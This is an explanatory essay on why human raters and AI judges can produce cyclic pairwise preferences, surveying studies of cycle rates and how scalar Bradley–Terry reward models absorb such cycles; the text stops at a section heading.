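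But the rater could defend each choice and still be a poor judge of helpfulness. If she only compares pairs in isolation, she can easily miss a gradual loss of clarity, just as Alice misses the difference between settings 750 and 751. Andreou cites Raffman's argument that a person can put two colour patches in different categories when she judges them singly and in the same category when she judges them as a pair. Similarly, a rater may call an answer unclear on its own but find it no less clear than its neighbour when she compares them.

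Voorhoeve and Binmore's reading fits this rater best. Her cycle would be a stable product of a shortcut and of how the pairs were presented, so asking her about the same pairs again would only reproduce it. Showing her A, B and C side by side, or asking her to compare each with the same fourth answer, would be more informative. If she then settles on a ranking, the cycle came from the shortcut. If she declines to rank some of the pairs, Handfield's account fits better. She has the kind of preference that Quinn defended only if she looks at all three answers, sees the cycle and stands by every choice.

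## Can an undefined word such as "helpful" cause cycles by itself?

A rater can produce a cycle if nobody has told her which difference between the answers counts, even when every difference is obvious to her. Suppose a form asks which of two answers is shorter but doesn't say whether to count words or characters. Answer A has 10 words and 80 characters, B has 11 words and 75 characters, and C has 12 words and 70 characters. The rater counts words for the first two pairs, picking A over B and B over C. For the last pair she counts characters and picks C over A. Unlike the rater who ignored small gaps in clarity, she produces a cycle by interpreting the instruction differently from one pair to the next.

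"Helpful" leaves raters far more to decide, often by design. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many protocols for collecting preferences underspecify the criteria, especially when the raters are experts, because the people collecting the data don't think it is their place to prescribe them. The reward model must then learn the criteria from the raters' choices, which is harder if the criteria change between choices.

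*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) separates two situations in which written principles leave the decision to the rater. In conflict, some principles favour one answer and some the other. In indifference, no principle favours either answer. Pairs that a rater settles by flipping a coin are cases of indifference. Underspecification causes harm when principles conflict, because the rater then has a good reason to pick either answer and must decide which reason takes priority.

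### One rater who changes standards

Suppose three answers to the rug question are easy to tell apart. A is a long, polite explanation with no wrong steps. B is a curt list with one wrong step. C is a warm note of medium length with several wrong steps.

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

When the rater compares A with B, she notices the wrong step in B and picks A for its accuracy. When she compares B with C, she notices the length and picks B. When she compares A with C, she thinks of the panicking host and picks C for its tone. She is sure of every choice, and the three choices form a cycle.

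If she applied any one of these standards to all three pairs, she would have a ranking. An undefined word therefore produces a cycle only if its possible standards rank the answers differently and the rater switches between them. Of the 27 ways to assign the three standards to the three pairs, 9 give a cycle, so a rater who picked a standard at random for each pair would produce a cycle a third of the time. A rater who chose the better answer in each pair by coin flip would produce one a quarter of the time.

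It is less clear how much real raters switch between standards. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked raters to give a reason for each choice from a list including "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise" and "less harmful". If different standards caused most disagreements, raters who gave the same reason should have agreed more often. The association between giving the same reason and agreeing fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often, which could mean they were torn between standards or the answers were close.

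If the same feature stands out every time a rater sees a given pair, repeating the comparisons will reproduce the cycle unless someone first tells her which standard to use. If the cycle then disappears, it arose because she was switching standards between pairs, and her preferences were never cyclic by any one standard.

### Three raters who never change

A group can produce the same cycle without any rater switching criteria. Suppose one rater always judges by accuracy, another by brevity and a third by tone. Each rater's ranking, shown as a row of the table, is complete and transitive. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

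No rater in this group has cyclic preferences. If a developer sent each pair to one of the three raters at random, the recorded choices would form a cycle a third of the time, just as if a single rater had been switching standards.

The paradox also turns up in measurements that leave nothing to a rater's judgement. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat the metrics of a language model benchmark as voters. On its formal logic questions, they compare three older models:

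| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The search shows that cycles are easy to find, but it doesn't show that a typical set of metrics produces one.

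### How likely are majority cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model can represent a group's preferences. They require only that if a majority prefers one answer to another, the reward model gives the first a higher score, by any margin. Assuming no exact ties, they prove that such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

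One direction follows from the fact that scores can't form a cycle. In the other direction, answers without a cycle can be lined up so that each beats all those after it, and the scores can then simply fall along the line. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so it is enough to check triples. (The theorem says that suitable scores exist, not that training finds them. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to a mixed group amounts to a different voting rule, the Borda count, which can put the answers in another order.)

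Their next result concerns how likely a cycle is. Suppose each rater independently draws a ranking of n answers, with every ranking equally likely. For any number of raters from three upwards, they prove that

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches certainty as the number of answers grows.

The proof is easiest to follow with three raters. If each ranks three answers at random, there are 216 possible combinations of rankings, and 12 of them give a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. A longer list can be split into separate groups of three, each with an independent 17 in 18 chance of containing no cycle. The more groups there are, the less likely it is that none of them contains a cycle. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16% for nine answers, 44% for 30 and 85% for 100. The true figures are higher because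 the argument uses only some of the possible triples, such as three of the 84 in a list of nine answers.

These percentages are the chance that the list contains at least one cycle. Any particular triple has only a 1 in 18 chance of being cyclic, however long the list is. A reward model might therefore match the majority on most pairs even when it can't match it on all of them. Liu and colleagues leave open how far short it would fall.

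The Luce model allows some answers to be more popular than others by giving each one a weight. A rater draws her favourite with a probability proportional to the weights, then draws her second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle again approaches certainty as the list of answers grows.

This second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Under the drawing rule, a rater ranks A above B with probability

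weight of A / (weight of A + weight of B)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population as a whole therefore fits a scalar reward model perfectly, and the cycles appear because only a few raters vote. Suppose A has twice the weight of B, and B twice the weight of C. Three raters then produce a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time, but a thousand raters would almost never produce one. The theorem holds the number of raters fixed while the number of answers grows, so there are always new answers too close in popularity for a small panel to order reliably.

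### Do real raters fit these assumptions?

The theorems assume that every rater has a strict ranking of all the answers, but many raters don't seem to have one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten of the raters gave their overall preference between the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which raters gave different scores to identical content. It classifies 25 as "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences that the rater constructed while answering.

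Liu and colleagues argue that less rational raters would make the case against reward models even stronger. That is true if the raters have settled preferences that are cyclic. If they have no settled preference, an extra cycle in their votes is noise, and leaving it out doesn't make a reward model worse.

Real raters also don't rank answers at random. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements between raters to several causes, including prompts with more than one valid reading, different tastes in length and format, and different reactions to refusals. But it cites earlier work in which a rater's judgement of correctness matched her judgement of overall quality almost perfectly. A shared dislike of wrong answers makes raters' rankings more similar and cycles rarer.

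Some kinds of disagreement cannot produce a majority cycle. Suppose raters differ only over length. One likes 50 words, another 100 and another 200, and each prefers answers closer to her own ideal. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, and Gordienko and colleagues list single-peakedness among the conditions that keep majority rankings transitive. In their benchmark data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics were single-peaked in every subject. Cycles become possible when some raters care most about length, others about accuracy and others about tone.

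Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few answers, whereas their theorems describe long lists. They justify this on the grounds that a language model can generate any number of answers to a prompt. Their results show that majority cycles can arise even when every rater is perfectly consistent, but the probabilities come from their model of raters and are not estimates for a real rating team.

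### Fix the context first, then compare

An underspecified question can be made specific before anyone answers it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the judgement into two steps. The first selects a context, such as who the user is or which criterion matters, and the second compares the answers given that context. They cite agreement of only about 65% between human raters on ordinary comparisons, and argue that many of these judgements would reverse if the rater knew more. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

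They also prove that the error in a predicted preference can't exceed the sum of two parts:

total error ≤ error given the right context + change in the prediction from assuming the wrong context

Usually, a more specific context makes the comparison easier but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred answer is A", which would make the comparison trivial, but finding that context would be as hard as the original problem.

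To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the context decides the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, while an answer about profits is better for a student in a business competition. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of the labels. Pitis and colleagues then trained a reward model on the examples and compared its accuracy with and without context, both on new examples of the same kind and on existing preference data:

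| Test | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| New examples, context given as a criterion | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| New examples, context given as a scenario | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Reward Bench | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed by GPT-4 | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context inferred from the user's choice | 77.2% | 90.9% |

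The first two rows show that the model can use a context, but their examples are impossible to judge without one. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbot answers, is closer to ordinary rating. A guessed context reduced the error there by less than one percentage point. The larger gain came when GPT-4 had seen which answer the user chose, which a real system would not know for a new pair.

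Pitis and colleagues measured accuracy but did not measure cycles. Their reward model gives each answer a score within a context, so it can't produce a cycle while the context stays the same. But for Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 wrote each context after seeing the prompt and both answers. If a developer did this for A against B, B against C, and A against C, GPT-4 might choose accuracy, brevity and tone in turn, and the cycle would return. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the context for the prompt before looking at any pair of answers.

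A profile of the user is one way to do this. In another experiment, GPT-4 inferred a profile from 32 example choices, and the reward model used it on the whole test set. Accuracy averaged 76%, compared with 53% without a profile and 80% with the true one. However, GPT-4 Turbo had labelled the preferences, so the result is weak evidence of how well profiles capture real people.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, gave human raters and AI judges the context missing from users' questions, written as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. Agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points among humans and 3 to 10 among AI judges, and raters less often justified their choices by style. The added context changed which language model won some comparisons. The human raters also had to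 check each answer against the context before choosing, which may explain part of their gain in agreement. If agreement started at 65%, a gain of five points would mean raters still disagreed on 30% of comparisons.

Models don't reliably use the context they receive, either. When Pitis and colleagues told reward models that bad answers should get the higher ratings, several kept preferring the good ones. *PairPref* (2026) tests whether more recent models can apply a user's stated preference in one situation and set it aside in another. Models choosing between replies got both situations right in 24% to 66% of cases. When they wrote their own answers, they usually applied the preference in both situations. In one example, the only coffee available was in an urn and wasn't the kind the user preferred, and the model advised postponing coffee to visit another shop.

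### What a clearer instruction can remove

A rater who is given a single standard and follows it has no reason to switch to another. A list of principles may still leave room for switching, because it can leave their order of priority open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites an analysis showing that the order of priority used in practice differs between datasets and between annotators.

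An instruction can also rank the criteria. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters put correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise tied. They could also report a tie. This works well if "tied in correctness" means that both answers are right or both are wrong, and the raters had a reference answer to check against. If it means "about equally correct", the instruction recreates the rule that produced a cycle from clarity and completeness.

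Close cases remain even with detailed criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters scored outputs of different quality against rubrics, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. If raters had to pick a winner on each criterion, many picks would be guesses.

Raters can also disagree when they all understand the standard. Suppose they are asked to judge three answers by tone alone. One may find C the warmest, while another finds it patronising and a third barely notices its tone. If their rankings differ in the pattern that Condorcet described, the majority preferences will again form a cycle, even though every rater followed the instruction.

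## How often do people and AI judges give cyclic judgements?

A researcher can count cycles only if a rater has compared all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, and ordinary preference data rarely include all three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. Vote scores put comments in order, so these preferences cannot form a cycle, however inconsistent the voters were. Chatbot Arena contributes another 33,000 conversations, with one comparison in each.

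Researchers who want to measure how often cycles occur therefore usually have to collect comparisons for that purpose. This costs much less with an AI judge than with people, which is probably why recent studies of text mostly measure AI judges.

### What guessing would produce

The 25% cycle rate for coin flips is the right benchmark only for studies that forbid ties and count triples one at a time.

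Some studies count the share of larger sets of answers that contain at least one cycle. Four answers make six pairs, which gives 64 possible combinations of choices. Only 24 of these are consistent rankings, so a judge who guesses at random produces at least one cycle 62.5% of the time. With eight answers, the same judge would avoid cycles about once in 6,700 attempts.

Recording ties greatly reduces the number of strict cycles. Researchers often show an AI judge each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and record a tie if the verdict changes. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would tie on half of its pairs and produce a strict cycle in only 3% of triples, but 59% of its triples would still violate transitivity. Besides the strict cycles, 37.5% of triples would show intransitive indifference, where the judge ties A with B and B with C but not A with C. In another 19%,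 it would prefer A to B and B to C but tie A with C.

### Tversky's gambles

Psychologists were looking for cyclic preferences long before people began rating chatbots. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky had eight students choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5. In each later one, the chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made it hard to tell neighbouring gambles apart by their odds.

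Tversky expected the students to choose like the rater who put clarity before completeness. They would take the larger prize when the odds differed slightly, but the better odds when the difference was large. Each student saw every pair 20 times and could not declare a tie. Most of them chose roughly as he predicted, and their majority choices formed cycles.

Tversky picked these eight from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of the pattern in an earlier session. His experiment is therefore evidence that some people can choose in cycles, but it doesn't show how common this is among people in general.

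Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined his data, along with more than 20 other studies, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't establish a cyclic preference, because a student might have a complete ranking on every trial but change it between trials. Suppose she spends a third of her time with each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. She will then choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, as Condorcet's three voters do collectively.

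A test for this explanation follows from the fact that any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle. If a person only ever switches between rankings, her choice rates must satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2

and the same must hold for the reverse cycle. Rates of 67% add up to exactly 2 and pass. Rates of 80% add up to 2.4, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues conclude that the data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

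A person can pass the test without having transitive preferences. Someone who held one cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time and pass easily. The reanalysis mainly shows how much evidence it takes to establish a cyclic preference. Most studies of text record a single round of three choices, which is far too little.

### People who rate text

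Work on search engines comes closer to the rater's task. Kai Hui and Klaus Berberich's *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2017) asked crowd workers which of two documents was more relevant to a query. Hui and Berberich combined several workers' judgements of each pair and found that the results were transitive when workers had to pick a document, but not when workers could call the two equally relevant.

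A tie option can reduce the number of cycles, because raters make fewer forced guesses, and still make the data less transitive. It lets raters record intransitive indifference, which a forced-choice form cannot capture. For example, a rater may tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C.

There is little direct evidence of how often people give cyclic judgements when they compare chatbot answers. None of the studies of AI judges described below reports a cycle rate for human raters, even those that use human ratings as their standard. Two of them use SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people scored from 1 to 5, and preferences derived from such scores cannot form a cycle.

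The raters mentioned earlier, who compared the same answers three days apart, preferred the same one 68% of the time. We can use this to estimate roughly how often inconsistency alone would produce cycles. A rater who picks her favourite in every pair 80% of the time would repeat her choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If her favourites form a ranking, her inconsistency would produce a cycle in 16% of triples. The estimate rests on only 75 comparisons and assumes that she is equally consistent in every pair, but it suggests that a human cycle rate in the teens would not be evidence of cyclic preferences.

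### AI judges that have to choose

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, as judges of answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. The judge had to name the better of two answers. They averaged the probability it gave each answer over both orders of presentation, and counted the answer with the higher average as preferred.

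GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0% of triples when the three models that wrote the answers were far apart in overall quality, and in 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 21% to 23% of triples in every condition, which is not much better than guessing. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell which answers were better and relied on biases instead.

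These counts don't distinguish small violations of transitivity from large ones. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, giving A a 49% chance against C counts the same as giving it no chance. The study's second measure is therefore the gap between each probability and the value the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the other two. GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo by this measure too.

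Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, took 30 news articles from SummEval with eight summaries each. Four AI judges compared every pair of summaries three times on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and had to answer "A" or "B". Depending on the judge and the criterion, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for random guessing. But each article has 56 triples, and between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the average hides this unreliability. However, random guessing would produce a cycle for practically every article, so the judges were mostly consistent by both measures.

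Jahan and colleagues also tested AI judges on their questions. They asked each judge three times which answer in a pair was better, without offering a tie, and took the majority verdict. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although their cycle rates differed widely, all three agreed with the human preference in 68% to 69% of cases.

The cycle rate expected from guessing is less certain here. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if the judge picks B over both A and C, since no choice between A and C could then complete a cycle. If they left such triples out of the total, along with those in which B loses twice, a guesser would produce cycles 50% of the time instead of 25%. They also don't give the number of triples alongside the rates, so the precision of those rates is unclear.

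### AI judges that can declare a tie

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) let the AI judge declare a tie and also recorded a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order of the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five contained at least one violation of transitivity.

The second figure resembles the rate for coin flips only by coincidence. A judge that guessed under this procedure would violate transitivity in 94% of sets of four and more than 99% of sets of five. Besides cycles, the count of violations also includes intransitive indifference and triples where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C. Wang and colleagues find that most violations involve ties.

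Many of these ties come from how the study records verdicts. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when it comes second. The usual procedure records a tie because the verdict changed, although the judge clearly favours A overall. TrustJudge, the method Wang and colleagues propose, adds the probabilities from both orders and takes the most likely verdict. With GPT-4o, this cut violations in sets of four from 11.7% to 2.8%.

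They also asked judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Averaged over these three standards, Llama 3.1 70B violated transitivity in 45% of sets of four, compared with 7% when it judged overall quality. If a broad standard were the main cause of intransitivity, narrower ones should have lowered the rate. However, the two experiments used different questions and answers, so the standards may not explain the difference. Narrower standards may also produce more ties, as they did for the human raters in *JudgmentBench*, and more ties create more chances for intransitive indifference.

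*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the most recent models. It reports strict cycles in 5.0% of sets of four answers judged by GPT-5.2 and 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Judges could declare a tie and did so for about 8% of pairs. Coin flips without ties would produce a cycle in 62.5% of sets, but that benchmark is too easy to beat, because each set has one answer that people preferred and three that they rejected. A judge that always recognised the preferred answer and guessed among the other three would produce a cycle in 25% of sets, which is still well above either model's rate.

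Liu, Zhang and colleagues also gave one judge, Qwen3-32B, four versions of its instructions. The share of sets with a cycle ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%, and the version that produced the fewest cycles also had the lowest accuracy (77%, compared with 86% for the version that produced the most). They explain that cautious instructions lead the judge to declare more ties, leaving fewer choices that could form a cycle. So a low cycle rate can simply mean that a judge often declares ties.

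| Study | Judge | Ties | What the study counts | Rate | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No | Triples | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | No | Triples | 21–23% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | No | Triples | 0.8–4.1% | 25% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | No | Sets of eight with a cycle | 33–67% | Over 99.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | Triples | 4.7% | 25% or 50% |
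| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | No | Triples | 12.2% | 25% or 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Triples | 15.3% | 25% or 50% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Yes | Sets of four with a cycle | 5.0% | Below 62.5% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | Sets of four with a cycle | 8.2% | Below 62.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | Sets of four with any violation | 11.7% | 94% |

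None of these judges is a current model. The version of GPT-4-Turbo dates from November 2023, and GPT-5.2 is from late 2025. Today's best models may give cyclic judgements less often, since the stronger judge in Xu and colleagues' comparison was more consistent. However, the studies' designs differ too much for the table to show a trend over time.

### Do cycles gather where answers are nearly equal?

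If cycles come from close calls, they should be most common among answers of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo fits this prediction: its rate of cyclic judgements doubled when the three models it compared were similarly good. GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't, but if it was nearly guessing on every triple, its rate could not have risen much. The test is also indirect, because two models can be equally good overall while one gives a much better answer to a particular prompt.

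Gupta and Kumar report that cycles are concentrated in a few articles, typically those whose summaries differ only subtly. In the worst case, the judge Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples for one article. Random guessing would produce 14 on average, so the judge apparently could not tell these summaries apart. On the same criterion, it produced no cycles for half of the articles.

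SummEval's summaries are almost all fluent, which should make fluency the hardest criterion to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of cyclic triples was higher on fluency (3.3%) than on coherence (0.8%), but for Mistral Small it was slightly lower on fluency.

As with the coin-flipping rater, one close pair is not enough to produce a cycle, but a single mistake between answers of very different quality is. If a judge picks the worst of eight answers over the best and gets everything else right, that mistake creates six cycles, one with each answer in between. Such mistakes should be rarer than mistakes on close pairs, but each one adds several cycles.

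### Are the cycles random?

A judge can decide a close comparison the same way every time. Xu et al. and Jahan et al. both ran their AI judges at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a language model's output, so the cycles they found would probably recur if someone asked the same questions in the same way. This fits the rule of thumb that AI judgements are biased but not very noisy.

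The order in which answers are shown is one likely cause of cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle if it sees the pairs as A-B, B-C and C-A, but not if it sees the last pair as A-C. A milder bias has the same effect when the answers seem nearly equal to the judge. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4 Scout, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The three judges' cycle rates follow the same order, although three judges are too few to establish a connection.

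Averaging over both orders removes much of this bias, but GPT-4-Turbo still had some cycles after Xu and colleagues did so. They conclude that position matters a great deal but is not the only cause. Gupta and Kumar showed the judge each pair three times, so they cannot have used both orders equally often, and position may account for some of their cycles.

Order effects can also distort the cycle count. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models on sets of six chatbot replies and report an average cycle rate of 44% for judgements of how engaging the replies were. If each pair has one winner, at most eight of the 20 triples in a set of six can be cyclic, so the rate cannot exceed 40%. However, their formula counts the two directions of a cycle separately. If they applied it to raw probabilities, a judge that favours whichever reply it sees first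 could count as preferring A to B and also B to A, and the same triple could count twice. The 44% figure is still a sign of very inconsistent judging, but it should not be compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

A cycle caused by the order of the answers does not reflect a considered preference, but it would reappear if the comparisons were repeated in the same order, as would a cycle caused by a fixed rule. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to reverse the order as well as spell out the criterion.

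### Filtering cycles out of AI feedback

*Voting with the Graph* treats cycles as errors and deletes them before they reach the policy. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. The method, called Topological Consensus Rewards, then has three steps:

1. It puts the answers in order. An answer that no other answer beats goes to the front, and one that beats no other goes to the back. When neither kind is left, the answer with the most wins minus losses goes next.
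2. It deletes every choice that contradicts this order.
3. It rewards each answer by its wins minus its losses among the choices that remain.

The argument for deletion assumes that the answers have a true ranking and that each choice matches it independently, with the same probability above 50%. Under these assumptions, a wrong choice between two answers far apart in the ranking tends to take part in more cycles than a correct one, about four times as many if 80% of choices are correct. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted choices were errors, compared with 20% of all choices. These results show that the method works if cycles are noise, but they cannot show that real cycles are noise, because the simulations generated every choice from a true ranking plus random error.

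The gain in training was small. A model trained with the filter scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, while one trained on ordinary win rates scored 51.6%. Each figure is an average of five runs that varied by about one point. A method that fits a score to all the choices, including the contradictory ones, reached 52.5%. An improvement also would not prove that the deleted choices were mistakes, since a policy might learn more easily from a consistent reward even if the judge's preferences really were cyclic.

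Gupta and Kumar tried a similar repair on rankings of summaries and found that it did not reliably bring them closer to human rankings. They infer that the cycles are noise without a systematic direction. But they also point out that there were too few cycles for the repair to change much, whatever had caused them. *ELSPR* (2025) instead proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train AI judges, and notes that an earlier attempt to reduce them with six different prompts had limited success.

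Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some cycles may be genuine because answers can excel in different ways, one in accuracy and another in creativity, and that the filter may then discard valid preferences. Their instructions to the judge could also allow such cycles. The instructions used for their main results rank five criteria, with weights from 30% down to 10%, but tell the judge to ignore the weights if only one of the two answers has "significant factual errors". The judge can still produce a ranking if it decides what is significant for each answer separately, but if it decides by comparing the two answers, it may choose in a cycle like the rater who overlooked small differences in clarity.

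That rater preferred C to B, B to A, and A to C. Each answer has one win and one loss, so ordinary win rates would reward all three equally. The filter has to put one of them first, but nothing in her choices determines which. If it starts with A, it keeps A over C and C over B, deletes B over A, and gives A the highest reward and B the lowest. If it starts with B, B gets the highest reward and C the lowest. Comparisons with other answers might settle the order, but with only these three, the policy would learn a strict preference that the rater's choices do not support.

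## What does a scalar reward model do with ties and cycles?

A filter that deletes cycles may have to rank answers that a rater's choices leave level. A scalar reward model does this to every cycle without any filter, because it cannot represent one. For a fixed prompt, a cycle would require

r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A)

The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third.

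The prompt has to stay fixed because the model scores a prompt and an answer together. It can give a list of steps the higher score for one question and a lecture the higher score for another without being inconsistent.

Equal scores can't represent intransitive indifference either, because if r(A) = r(B) and r(B) = r(C), then r(A) = r(C). Scores could represent it if a tie meant "within a threshold of each other", as in Luce's semiorder, but the usual training method has no threshold. If raters give cyclic or tied judgements, training will still turn them into scores.

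### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose raters compare each pair of answers A, B and C equally often. They choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.405 and both B and C a score of 0.

| Choice | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| C over A | 60% | 40% |

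The model predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, the reverse of the data, and that B and C tie.

These scores are easy to check because the best fit must match each answer's total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 80 + 40 = 120 times, B wins 20 + 70 = 90 times, and C wins 30 + 60 = 90 times. B and C therefore get the same score, so the fit must predict the same win rate for A against each of them. That rate is 120/200 = 60%, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

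Every prediction in the table is 20 points too low. With three answers and the same number of comparisons for each pair, the errors are always equal around the cycle, because a model that predicts too many wins for A against C must predict too few for A against B. The fit effectively splits the raters' choices into a part that can be ranked and a cyclic part, and keeps only the part that can be ranked. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) makes a similar split explicit, and describes how a transitive model fitted to cyclic data is pulled towards the closest transitive approximation.

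"Closest" depends on the measure. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, but the ranking A, B, C agrees with more of those choices. It matches 63% of them, compared with 57% for the fitted scores if a coin flip decides between B and C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) notes that any global ranking has to collapse cycles into a linear order, so every ranking of such data is imperfect.

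A developer who looked only at the training loss could easily mistake this cycle for noise. The average loss is 0.680, barely below the 0.693 that a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair. A model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.595.

The misfit disappears entirely if one of the pairs is missing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, any two of the three probabilities determine the third, as *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) points out. Two pairs can therefore always be fitted exactly:

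| Pair that raters never compare | Fitted ranking | Prediction for the missing pair | What raters would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 78% of the time | A, 80% of the time |
| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 86% of the time | B, 70% of the time |
| A and C | A, B, C | A beats C 90% of the time | C, 60% of the time |

If raters' preferences among three answers form a cycle but the data lack one of the three comparisons, a scalar reward model can fit the other two with a confident ranking. Any of the three answers can come first, depending on which comparison is missing. Ordinary preference data rarely include all three pairs, so a real cycle is more likely to produce a confident ranking than a visibly poor fit.

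Statisticians have a practical reason to accept the restriction. The log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model is concave in the scores, so a search for the best fit cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with this property can exhibit intransitive preferences. The trade-off matters less for reward models, since a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights anyway.

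### Why the average win rate decides

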